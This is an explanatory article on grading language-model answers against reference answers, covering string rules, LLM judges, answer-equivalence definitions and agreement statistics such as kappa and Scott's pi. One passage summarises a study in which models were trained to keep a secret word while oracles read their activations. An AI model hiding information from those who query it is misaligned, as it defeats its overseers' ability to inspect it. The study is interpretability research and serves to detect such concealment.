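# Grading free-text answers against a reference answer: paraphrase, added detail and agreement with human raters

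## How a free-text answer is graded against a reference

Question answering is a common test for language models, in which the tester asks the model a factual question and checks the answer. In many of these tests the model answers in free text, meaning its own words, instead of picking from a list of options. The same correct answer can be a bare name, a full sentence, or a paragraph with dates and background, and the tester has to decide which of these count as right. Most test makers store a correct answer with each question and have a program compare the model's answer with it.

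The *reference answer* is the stored answer or short list of answers. The *candidate answer* is the text the model produces. The *grader* compares the two, and may be a few lines of string-handling code, a small model trained for the purpose, or a large language model.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) presents a typical case, SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference is "Wout Weghorst". A model answers that Wout Weghorst scored in the 83rd minute and again deep in stoppage time. The grader reads the question, the reference and the model's answer, and returns a verdict, here "correct". It doesn't have to look up the football result, because it only compares the answer with the reference. The tester repeats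 this for every question and reports the share of "correct" verdicts as the model's score.

Comparing a response with a reference answer is a substitute for checking whether the response is correct. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, express the difference in set notation. Let $A_Q$ be the set of all correct answers to a question $Q$, and $R$ the model's response. The tester wants to know whether $R \in A_Q$, but the grader checks only whether $R$ is equivalent to one stored answer $a$, given $Q$. The two checks agree as long as every correct answer is a rewording of $a$ and the grader judges equivalence correctly.

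### Why store a reference at all

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, since a program only has to check which option the model picked, but the options can reveal a lot about which one is right. Free-text questions remove these cues by leaving out the options. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on a version of the TruthfulQA test with two options per question. On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options, it reached 41%, where blind guessing gives 10%. A model that sees the question does not necessarily use these cues, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, but we cannot tell from a multiple-choice score whether it did.

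People could grade the free-text answers instead, and researchers still measure every automatic grader against human judgment. But human grading is slow. The graders in Chandak and colleagues' study, who had web search and calculators, spent more than a minute on each response. At one minute per response, grading one model's answers to SimpleQA would take about 72 hours.

A third option is to show a language model the question and the candidate answer, without a reference, and ask whether the candidate is right. The model must then be able to answer the question itself. When Chandak and colleagues tried this with two strong models, more than 80% of the grading errors were answers that the model accepted but people had marked wrong. Comparing the candidate with a reference is usually easier, but not always. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, for example, checking the candidate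 for a cycle is simpler than checking whether it is the same graph as the reference.

A question graded against a stored reference must also have only one correct answer. Question writers working with Wei and colleagues could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company". A second writer then answered each question independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers agreed. Questions written for multiple-choice tests often can't be reused this way. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from existing multiple-choice questions, they had to discard more than half, because many made sense only with the options in view.

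### String rules

Comparing answers automatically was already difficult before language models. In 1999 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations at the US standards institute NIST, added a track for systems that answer questions with short snippets of text. Human assessors judged the snippets, and the organisers hoped to reuse those judgments for later systems. They could do this in document search because every document has an identifier that links it to its earlier judgment. Voorhees and Tice (2000) noted in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* that answers have no such identifier. Two systems rarely return the same string, and a program can hardly tell whether the difference between a new string and a judged one matters. TREC's *Question Answering Collections* page offers answer patterns, which accept any string that fits a stored template,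 but describes them as only "a partial solution".

Later test makers mostly settled for simpler rules. The strictest is **exact match**, which passes a candidate answer only if it is identical to a reference answer after light normalisation, which removes differences that never matter. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading test in which every answer is a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage, ignored punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Many scripts also ignore capital letters.

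**Containment** is looser than exact match and accepts a candidate if the reference appears anywhere inside it. It correctly accepts the sentence about Weghorst's two goals, which exact match rejects. But it also accepts wrong answers such as "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" or "anyone but Wout Weghorst".

**Token F1** replaces the yes-or-no rule with a score from 0 to 1 for shared words (a token is, roughly, a word). Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, a survey of question-answering tests and metrics, write out its parts:

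$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{words shared with the reference}}{\text{words in the candidate}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{words shared with the reference}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision falls when the candidate contains extra words, and recall falls when it leaves out words in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. If a question has several references, the grader computes F1 against each and keeps the highest. The test score is the average over all questions.

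An example from Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, shows what can go wrong. The question asks what, other than many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain" and the candidate is "rain". The one word in the candidate also occurs in the reference, so precision is 1/1 = 1. The reference has two words and the candidate supplies one, so recall is 1/2. Then

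$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67.$$

The formula gives two thirds of full marks to an answer that describes a dry climate as wet. It gives "infrequent" the same weight as any other word, even though the correct answer depends on it. Exact match and containment both reject this candidate.

The stricter rules have the opposite problem of marking down correct answers, even when people wrote them. Rajpurkar and colleagues graded one person's answers to the SQuAD questions using other people's answers as references. The graded answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on token F1. Most of the mismatches came from added or omitted words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than from misunderstanding.

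### Graders that compare meaning

String rules compare only spelling. The next few kinds of grader use language models, starting with small ones, to account for what the words mean.

*Embedding similarity* turns text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. BERTScore, one widely used version, computes an embedding for every word in the candidate and in the reference and measures how closely they match. Semantic Answer Similarity instead feeds both answers together into one model, which outputs a similarity score. Both methods produce a degree of similarity, so the tester has to choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct. Srivastava and Memon report that verdicts can be sensitive to that choice. A more serious problem is that two answers can be very alike and still differ in the one respect the question asks about.

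A *trained matcher* is a small model that has learned from human judgments of pairs of answers. Bulian and colleagues' BEM, for instance, takes the question, the reference and the candidate as input and predicts whether a person would call the two answers equivalent.

*Entailment models* predict whether one statement follows from another. To use one as a grader, the tester combines the question with each answer to form two statements, then has the model check whether the candidate's statement implies the reference's. "Rain is typical of Southern California" does not imply "Infrequent rain is typical of Southern California", so a good entailment model should catch the error that token F1 rewards. Bulian and colleagues mention this as a possible use of a method that Jifan Chen and colleagues had built for checking answers without a reference.

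The last method is the *reference-based judge*, a general-purpose language model that receives the question, the reference and the candidate in a prompt and returns a verdict. Chandak and colleagues call this procedure answer matching. They argue that it became dependable only with recent models, and they note that two demanding tests, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, already rely on it. Most of the cost of a test run comes from generating the candidates, and the models in their study wrote longer responses when given answer options, so answer matching with a strong judge cost no more in total than multiple choice.

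### What goes into a judge prompt

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) print a 1,124-word judge prompt for *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. They adapted the prompt from OpenAI's original. It first instructs the judge to look at a question, a "gold target" (the reference) and a "predicted answer" (the candidate), and assign one of three grades. It then gives worked examples of each grade, with reasons, and most of these are about the names of Barack Obama's children. The remaining rules cover awkward cases. The judge should ignore capitals, punctuation and word order. The candidate may leave out any part of the reference that the question already implies, so "San Francisco" can match "San Francisco, California" if the question implies the state. For numbers, Haas and colleagues write the permitted range into the reference. If the reference is 120k with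 a range of 118k to 122k, "119k" is correct and "113k" is not.

The prompt can be much shorter than SimpleQA's. *Cortex* (2026) uses one sentence per grade, followed by the question, the reference, the candidate and an instruction to return a single letter. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) applies the SimpleQA prompt to a different set of questions and keeps one reference for each, on the grounds that the judge can recognise equivalent wordings without a list of them. String rules rely far more on having several references.

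The three grades come from Wei and colleagues, who illustrate them with the Weghorst question:

| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The candidate contains the whole reference and contradicts none of it | "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" |
| Incorrect | The candidate contradicts the reference, even in a hedged way | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
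| Not attempted | The candidate lacks the full reference but contradicts nothing | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The third grade separates wrong answers from questions the model declines to answer. Wei and colleagues compute the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly, then combine the two into an F-score, which is their harmonic mean. The formula is the same as for token F1, but it uses graded answers instead of word counts. In their 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and left 1.0% unattempted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and left 35.0% unattempted. Their F-scores were fairly close, at 38.4 and 35.0.

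The border between "incorrect" and "not attempted" affects the score, and graders that use the same three labels draw it in different places. An answer that gives half of the reference and says nothing false is not attempted under Wei and colleagues' written definition, but *Cortex* lists "incomplete" among the marks of an incorrect answer. In Haas and colleagues' examples, a bare "Malia" for the names of both Obama daughters is incorrect, but naming Malia while admitting uncertainty about the other daughter is not attempted. Some testers try to avoid borderline answers altogether. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, an account by the research organisation Epoch AI of how it runs the test, each question comes with a note telling the model that a wrong guess carries no penalty.

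Some judge prompts ask for a score instead of a label, such as one shown by Srivastava and Memon that uses a scale from 1 to 5. Their sample answer describes the Statue of Liberty accurately except that it dates the dedication to 1888 instead of 1886, and the judge gives it 4. Under Wei and colleagues' definitions, the same answer is incorrect because it contradicts the reference.

### Two kinds of error

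Any grader can make two kinds of error. A *false rejection* is a correct answer graded as wrong. Bulian and colleagues give the example of a question asking whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, with the reference "Napoleon's" and the candidate "Napoleon". Exact match rejects the candidate, and its token F1 is 0, because the two strings count as different words. A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer graded as correct. For example, a grader that uses token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5, one of the cut-offs Bulian and colleagues tried, accepts "rain" when the reference is "infrequent rain".

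False rejections lower a model's score and false acceptances raise it, so the two can cancel out. If a grader makes five of each in a hundred answers, the average score is exactly right even though a tenth of the verdicts are wrong. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that the grader works, and someone has to read individual verdicts to check.

Wei and colleagues read 300 of their judge's verdicts, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two. In a separate check, a third person answered 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions, and the judge marked 56 of those answers as incorrect. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 by hand and found that 15 were false rejections, which is 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of those the judge had rejected. They assumed that the judge had accepted no wrong answers among the other 944, and their estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty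 depends on that assumption.

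## When two differently worded answers count as the same

We can call a verdict a false rejection only if the candidate and the reference really do give the same answer, so we need a definition of "the same". Bulian and colleagues wrote one. They start from a question, a passage of text that contains both answers, a reference and a candidate. The candidate is a good answer in place of the reference if it meets two conditions:

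1. It contains at least the relevant information in the reference. It may contain more, but it may not leave out anything relevant.
2. It adds nothing misleading to the reference, and no excessive superfluous detail.

Answering "rain" when the reference answer is "infrequent rain" breaks condition 1. A candidate answer that named Napoleon as the liberator of Warsaw and then described his marriages would break condition 2. A little unnecessary detail is acceptable, and the person judging has to decide how much is too much.

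### Why the direction matters

Unlike ordinary equivalence, Bulian and colleagues' relation between a candidate answer and a reference need not hold in both directions. One of their questions asks why Warsaw's flora is very rich in species. The reference is "location", and the candidate is "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions". The candidate can replace the reference because it keeps the reason and explains it. If the two were swapped, the replacement would fail because "location" alone leaves out the explanation. A candidate can also improve on a reference by dropping irrelevant or misleading words. The reference therefore sets a minimum, and a better answer gets full credit.

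Human verdicts also depend on which answer is the reference. BEM, the trained matcher, agreed with the raters on 89.7% of test pairs, while a symmetrised version agreed on 84.6%.

Allowing additions means that a grader sometimes has to judge claims the reference doesn't support. Another question was which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency. The reference is "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". The raters could check the added claim about medication against the Wikipedia passage in front of them, but a grader with only the reference would have to know it already.

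Some grading methods require that neither answer contain anything material that the other lacks. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) made this a condition for full marks when they had a language model score answers against references from 0 to 1. They applied the method to answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that had failed exact match on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. On the answerable questions, 35.5% of Claude's non-matching answers and 41.2% of Gemini's scored at least 0.95, the threshold for acceptance.

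The same judge model then scored the same answers without the references. It saw the question and the passage, and had to decide whether the answer was complete and whether the passage supported it. It accepted 95.3% and 94.0%. Part of the gap probably comes from the two-way rule, since about half of the answers fell in the band for a meaningful omission or addition. But Sekharan and colleagues changed several things at once, including showing the judge the question, which it hadn't seen when comparing answers with references. They also had no human verdicts to check which set of scores was more accurate.

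### Why the question and the passage matter

A grader can't always tell what is relevant without seeing the question. Bulian and colleagues give the example of a question about which types of teachers are retiring the most, where the reference is "secondary school teachers" and the candidate is "secondary school". The two answers are equivalent here because the question is already about teachers. If it were about schools, they would differ.

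Answers in different units can also be equivalent. One question asks how much researchers think sea levels will rise from 1990 to 2100, and the reference is "50–140 cm". The candidate "0.5–1.4 m" has a token F1 of 0, but it is equivalent because it is the same quantity and the question doesn't ask for a particular unit.

Occasionally, a grader needs the passage to judge whether two answers are equivalent. For a question about who Tesla thought would run the world of the future, the reference is "women" and the candidate is "Queen Bees". The answers match because Tesla uses "Queen Bees" in the passage as a metaphor for women, but the candidate looks wrong without that context. Bulian and colleagues inspected 100 random examples and found that only 2–3% needed a closer look at the passage.

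Whether two answers are equivalent can even depend on the date. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022. Bulian and colleagues suggest recording when and where each judgment took place and treating that as part of the context.

### What the raters decided

To collect judgments, Bulian and colleagues showed raters a question, its Wikipedia passage, the reference (as the "first answer") and the candidate (as the "second answer"). The raters then worked through up to four yes/no questions:

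1. Is the second answer completely different from the first?
2. Would it tell the asker at least as much, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading information or too much superfluous information?

A "yes" to question 1 or question 2 ended the rating. The candidate counted as equivalent if the rater answered "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. Questions 3 and 4 recorded what was wrong with candidates that were related to the reference but couldn't replace it. An earlier, shorter wording asked only whether one answer could replace the other, and it caused frequent confusion. The final wording also avoids the word "equivalent", which raters might have understood differently.

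The candidates came from systems that answer SQuAD questions by copying a stretch of the passage. After removing candidates that matched a reference exactly, Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples. Raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, so more than half of the answers that exact match would have rejected were acceptable. The share was higher for better systems. It was 39% of ratings for BiDAF, the weakest of the three systems on SQuAD's development questions, and 59% for Luke, one of the strongest.

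Two ratings of the same example, picked at random, agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.84, above the customary minimum of 0.8. Both figures come from the 2,503 examples that received more than one rating, and Bulian and colleagues sought repeat ratings only for answers from one system, XLNet. Only one person rated each of the other six sevenths of the examples.

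### Why token F1 is not a scale of correctness

Among answers with a token F1 above zero, a higher score isn't a sign of a more correct answer, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean an answer is twice as correct as one with 0.3. Bulian and colleagues' paper describes the human verdicts in two ways that don't quite agree, but both support this conclusion. Its introduction reports a similar ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers for all scores above zero, while a later section reports that raters accepted almost all answers above zero.

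A good answer can even score lower than a wrong one. The long answer about Warsaw's location is better than its reference but scores 0.14, because most of its words don't appear in the reference. Another question asks about the believed relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of problems in computer science. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8.

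Bulian and colleagues found that an F1 cut-off of 0.2 best reproduced the raters' verdicts on their training data. An answer that scores just above 0.2 is more likely to be fully acceptable than to be one-fifth correct.

### Eight classes of answer

A scale of correctness would have to separate the different ways an answer can depart from the reference. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight classes and illustrates several of them with the request "Name three cities in Europe". The table illustrates all eight with invented answers to that request, taking "Paris, Rome and Madrid" as the reference.

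| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical to the reference | "Paris, Rome and Madrid" |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | "Three European cities are Madrid, Paris and Rome" |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also right | "Vienna, Oslo and Lisbon" |
| Overinclusive-valid | The right answer plus true extras | "Paris, which lies on the Seine, Rome and Madrid" |
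| Partial | Only part of what the question requires | "Paris and Rome" |
| Overinclusive-invalid | The right answer plus something false | "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo" |
| Invalid | A wrong answer | "Cairo, Lima and Tokyo" |
| Contradictory | Denies the reference or the premise of the question | "Europe doesn't have three cities" |

The table lists the classes from best to worst, with the top three tied. Yotkova and colleagues use this order to test automatic metrics. A good metric's average score should fall from each level to the next.

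Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 8,827 answers for the test data, each meant to fit a particular class. Human annotators relabelled 1,638 of them and mostly agreed with the intended class. When they disagreed, they tended to choose a class close to it in the ordering. Only one person relabelled each of these answers, so we don't know how often two people would choose the same class.

### Where the order is open to dispute

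The most contested part of the ranking is the order of a partial answer and a correct answer with valid extra information. Yotkova and colleagues rank the answer with extra information higher but accept that some applications may need a different order. Their automatic metric, CAP, ranks the partial answer higher, as a side effect of how it weights its comparisons.

Bulian and colleagues' definition is stricter about omissions than additions. An answer that leaves out something relevant always fails, while true additions are a problem only if they mislead or become excessive. This fits how people use answers, since someone who wanted three cities can skip an added remark about the Seine but can't work out from "Paris and Rome" that the third is Madrid. Sekharan and colleagues' two-way scale puts meaningful omissions and meaningful additions in the same band.

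One reason to prefer the partial answer is that added detail is valid only if someone has checked it. "Paris, which lies on the Seine" gives both the reader and the grader one more claim to verify. The reference lists three cities and doesn't mention rivers, so a grader that relies on it alone can't tell whether the added detail is true. But an answer with added detail ranks above a partial answer if the detail is true and below it if the detail is false, so the grader needs outside knowledge to rank it.

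The choice of which answers to accept can change which model looks best. Yotkova and colleagues had people sort three models' answers to a sample of 1,000 questions into classes. If a tester accepts the top three classes and valid extras but rejects partial answers, GPT-4o has 827 acceptable answers, Qwen3-8B has 811 and Gemini 2.0 Flash has 532. If the tester accepts partial answers instead of valid extras, Gemini narrowly leads with 669, Qwen3-8B has 659 and GPT-4o has 651. Gemini gave 251 partial answers, compared with 37 from GPT-4o.

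Where to rank answers with false additions is also debatable. "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo" and "Paris, which lies on the Rhine, Rome and Madrid" are both overinclusive-invalid and rank below "Paris and Rome". The low rank seems fair for the first answer, which gets the requested list wrong. The second gives a correct list, and its only error is in a detail the question didn't ask for. One grading prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) instructs the grader to ignore errors in details outside the question, which would make the second answer correct.

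"Invalid" and "contradictory", at the bottom of the order, are hard to tell apart when a question has only one right answer. If the reference is 1886, the answer "1888" is wrong and also contradicts the reference.

"Alternative-correct" belongs at the top only if the aim is to grade correctness. "Vienna, Oslo and Lisbon" is a correct reply, but it keeps none of the information in "Paris, Rome and Madrid", so it isn't equivalent to the reference in Bulian and colleagues' sense.

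### "Tree" for "leaf"

Two answers can also be close in meaning without being interchangeable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) contains an example. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Bersia and Gaintseva trained models to keep a word, such as "leaf", secret. They then fed these models' internal activity to an oracle and asked it for the word.

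They graded the oracle's output in two ways. A string rule accepted any output that contained the word, so "leafy" passed and "foliage" failed. Claude Sonnet also scored each guess from 0 to 3:

- 3 for the word itself or an inflection of it
- 2 for a close neighbour in meaning or a good clue
- 1 for a broad category only
- 0 for an unrelated word or a refusal

A score of 2 or 3 counted as "semantic recovery". The paper gives "tree" for "leaf" as one example of a success that the string rule misses.

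"Tree" is not equivalent to "leaf" under Bulian and colleagues' definition. The oracle has to name a word, so the relevant information is the word itself, and "tree" is the wrong one. "Foliage" fails for the same reason, although it is closer in meaning. Bersia and Gaintseva also treat "tree" and "leaf" as different answers, and they report exact and semantic results separately. They wanted to know how much an oracle picks up about a hidden concept, and "tree" is good evidence that it has picked up something.

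Giving credit for close answers raised every oracle's score. On models trained to give hints about their word, scores rose from 94% to 99% for an oracle trained on the unmodified model, from 71% to 86% for oracles trained on models with a different secret, and from 35% to 51% for oracles trained on models with the same secret. The order stayed the same, so the main finding, that an oracle trained on a model with a given secret becomes worse at reporting that secret, doesn't depend on the lenient grading.

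In a test of factual knowledge, the same leniency would reward errors. If the question is which part of a plant carries out most of its photosynthesis, "tree" is wrong. Under Yotkova and colleagues' classes, both "tree" and "submarine" would be invalid. Very small differences can also matter. Bulian and colleagues report that raters did not accept "June" as equivalent to "every June", although the two share their main word and have a token F1 of about two thirds.

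### Relevant to whom?

Both conditions in the definition depend on what is relevant, which depends on why someone is asking. Potts (2012), in *Goal-driven Answers in the Cards Dialogue Corpus*, starts from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg's observation that the goal of a conversation determines how much detail an answer needs. "My office", "California" and "the U.S." can each be a good or useless answer to "Where are you?", depending on the conversation.

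Potts looked for this effect in the records of 1,266 games in which two players searched a maze for playing cards. Neither player could see where the other was, so they had to ask, and Potts collected 849 answers to an explicit or implied "Where are you?" Potts found that the level of detail varied with the players' immediate goal. "Upper left" was enough when they were dividing up the board, but they needed something like "two squares away from the upper left corner" when they had to meet or find a particular card.

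This is a problem for the definition. "Upper left" can replace the more exact answer when players are splitting the board, but not when they are trying to meet and need the exact position. The question and both answers are worded the same in each case, so whether the answers are equivalent depends on the players' purpose, which most test sets don't record.

Factual tests usually seem to have an obvious default purpose. Bulian and colleagues' raters had to consider what an answer would convey to "someone asking this question". Nobody told them who that person was or what the information was for, yet they agreed 92% of the time, presumably because they imagined much the same asker. But agreement is easier on SQuAD, because raters can see the passage each question is about and the candidate answers are short extracts from it. We shouldn't expect as much agreement on questions like "Where are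 you?".

Test writers can also make a question's purpose clearer in its wording, as SimpleQA's writers did by asking "which city" instead of "where". The grading prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* relies on similar wording, since it includes an instruction to compare dates "at the precision the question asks". If a question asks for the year, a candidate answer can leave out the day without losing anything relevant.

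Assessors will still disagree about some answers. In a summary of TREC's first question-answering track, Voorhees and Tice (2000) concluded that assessors have legitimate differences of opinion even about short factual answers, and that users of these systems will too. NIST's *QA Judgments*, a slide from a later TREC presentation, lists the typical causes as the level of detail in names and dates and the context that an assessor assumes. According to the same slide, comparisons between systems stayed stable despite these differences. That makes sense if a strict assessor marks every system down by a similar amount. This stability is less reassuring when one model tends to say too little and another too much, as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did in Yotkova and colleagues' sample.

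## How agreement with human raters is measured

Researchers measure how often a grader is wrong by having people grade some of the same answers and comparing the verdicts. They usually report the result as one number, such as "96% agreement" or "a kappa of 0.8". These numbers are easy to misread, so a small example is useful.

In a hypothetical example, people grade 1,000 answers and accept 800. An automatic grader accepts 760 of those 800 and 20 of the 200 that people rejected.

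| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| People reject | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

If we take the human verdicts as the standard, the grader has made 40 false rejections and 20 false acceptances.

### Percent agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of answers on which both sides give the same verdict:

$$p_o = \frac{760 + 180}{1000} = 0.94$$

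But a useless grader can also score well. A program that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with people on 800 of the 1,000, or 80%. Guessing also raises agreement. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a grader that can judge only 60% of the answers. If it flips a coin for the other 40%, it gets half of those right, and its agreement rises to 80%.

### Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi

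Chance-corrected statistics subtract the agreement that luck would produce. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi share one formula:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

*Cohen's kappa* computes $p_e$ from each side's own acceptance rate. Let $h$ be the share of answers that people accept and $g$ the share that the grader accepts. If the two sides gave verdicts at these rates but paid no attention to the answers, they would both accept a share $hg$ and both reject a share $(1-h)(1-g)$. In the example, $h$ is 0.80 and $g$ is 0.78, so

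$$p_e = 0.80 \times 0.78 + 0.20 \times 0.22 = 0.668$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.668}{1 - 0.668} \approx 0.82$$

The program that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0, because its 80% agreement is exactly what chance predicts.

*Scott's pi* assumes that both sides accept at the same rate and estimates that rate by the average $m = (h+g)/2$. Chance agreement is then $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. In the example, $m$ is 0.79, $p_e$ is 0.6682, and pi is also about 0.82.

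Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used kappa in an early version of *Judging the Judges* and then switched to pi. They objected that kappa takes a difference between the two acceptance rates as given, even though testers want to catch a grader that accepts too much or too little. Pi penalises the difference slightly. If people accept a share $h$ of the answers and the grader accepts a share $g$, pi's chance level exceeds kappa's by $(h-g)^2/2$, so pi is never higher than kappa. The gap between the chance levels is usually small. It is 0.02 when people accept 80% of the answers and the grader only 60%. For graders that come close to human verdicts, we can read kappa and pi in much the same way.

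### Balanced error

*Balanced error* is the average of two error rates: the share of correct answers the grader rejects and the share of wrong answers it accepts.

$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{40}{800} + \frac{20}{200}\right) = \frac{5\% + 10\%}{2} = 7.5\%$$

A grader that accepts every answer or rejects every answer has a balanced error of 50%. Unlike kappa, balanced error doesn't change with the share of correct answers in the sample, as long as the two error rates stay the same.

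The two rates are also worth reporting separately, because their effect on a model's score depends on how often the model is right. The grader in the example gives 78% to a model that people score at 80%. If the same error rates applied to a model that people score at 50%, the grader would give it 52.5%, so it would underrate the stronger model and overrate the weaker one.

### What one figure can hide

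Suppose that 100 of the 800 correct answers are worded unlike the reference, and that 36 of the 40 false rejections fall on them. The grader then rejects 36% of the correct paraphrases but only 0.6% of the other correct answers (4 of 700). Agreement is still 94%, kappa 0.82 and balanced error 7.5%, the same as if the 40 false rejections were spread evenly across the correct answers.

Overall agreement would still look respectable if the grader rejected all 100 paraphrases and changed none of its other verdicts. Agreement would be 87.6% and kappa 0.67. A widely used scale, also applied in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), classes a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement and anything higher as "almost perfect".

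An overall agreement figure therefore can't show that a grader handles paraphrases well. That requires a separate error rate for correct answers with unusual wording. A small random sample won't contain many of these. In the example, a random sample of 200 answers would include about 20 correct paraphrases, and the grader would wrongly reject about seven of them.

### Thirteen graders on quiz questions

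Thakur and colleagues made one of the first broad comparisons of language models as graders, using models from 2023 and 2024. They had nine models answer 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short reference answers. Eleven language models then graded the answers, as did two string-matching methods, exact match and containment. The human raters were told to accept an answer if it meant the same as a reference answer.

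Thakur and colleagues chose an easy task so that ambiguous questions wouldn't obscure the graders' mistakes. Three people rated 1,200 of the answers, and on average each agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with a pi of 0.96. This slightly overstates how well people agree, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. The same data imply that pairs of raters agreed on average on about 97% of answers. After this check, one person rated each answer.

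The table shows a selection of the results. Its last column is a measure of leniency, explained below.

| Grader | Scott's pi | Leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Containment | 0.64 | – |
| Exact match | 0.47 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | 0.87 |

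The best graders had a pi within about 0.08 of the human figure, and the others fell well short. Percent agreement made these differences hard to see. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its pi was only 0.59. Some graders with more than 90% agreement gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the score people gave it.

The figure for exact match is unreliable. It comes from repeated samples of 300 questions, and its standard deviation across them was 0.29, compared with about 0.01 or less for every other grader. Elsewhere the paper implies a value of about 0.32. Exact match also depended heavily on which model it was grading. It accepted one of the 400 answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, while human raters accepted 226.

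To measure leniency, Thakur and colleagues imagine that a judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability $P_+$. Both quantities follow from the two error rates. If $r$ is the share of correct answers rejected and $w$ the share of wrong answers accepted, then

$$P_c = 1 - r - w, \qquad P_+ = \frac{w}{r + w}$$

$P_c$ is therefore 1 minus twice the balanced error. $P_+$ is the leniency in the table, and a value above 0.5 means the judge accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejects correct ones. Ten of the eleven language models were above 0.5. The exception was JudgeLM, which was trained specifically for judging.

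A judge that is lenient in this sense can still score models too low. GPT-4 Turbo had a leniency of 0.69, but it gave seven of the nine models a lower score than people did. Most of the answers were correct, so a low rate of false rejections produced about as many errors as a higher rate of false acceptances. Llama 3 70B, with a leniency of 0.90, scored all nine models too high, by between 1 and 7.5 points.

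Some errors were much harder to catch than others. Thakur and colleagues labelled the mistakes in 900 answers from a small Llama model and checked which ones the judges caught. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama 3 70B rejected 97%. For answers that were too vague, such as "Edward" for Edward VI in a list of Tudor monarchs, the rates were only 34% and 23%, even though these two judges had among the highest values of pi in the study.

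A model that agrees well with human raters on ordinary answers can still misgrade strange ones. Thakur and colleagues gave judge models the word "Yes", and then "Sure", as the answer to every question. Llama 2 70B accepted many of these, though it agreed fairly well with people on real answers. Some judges rejected answers copied word for word from the list of reference answers.

### Newer graders

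Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and harder questions. They took questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and removed the answer options. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B answered them. Two of the researchers independently graded about 800 answers for each test by comparing them with the reference.

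Even Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, agreed with the two human raters almost as closely as they agreed with each other. Larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the human range. Older models did poorly at the same task, which is consistent with the pi of 0.47 that Thakur and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B.

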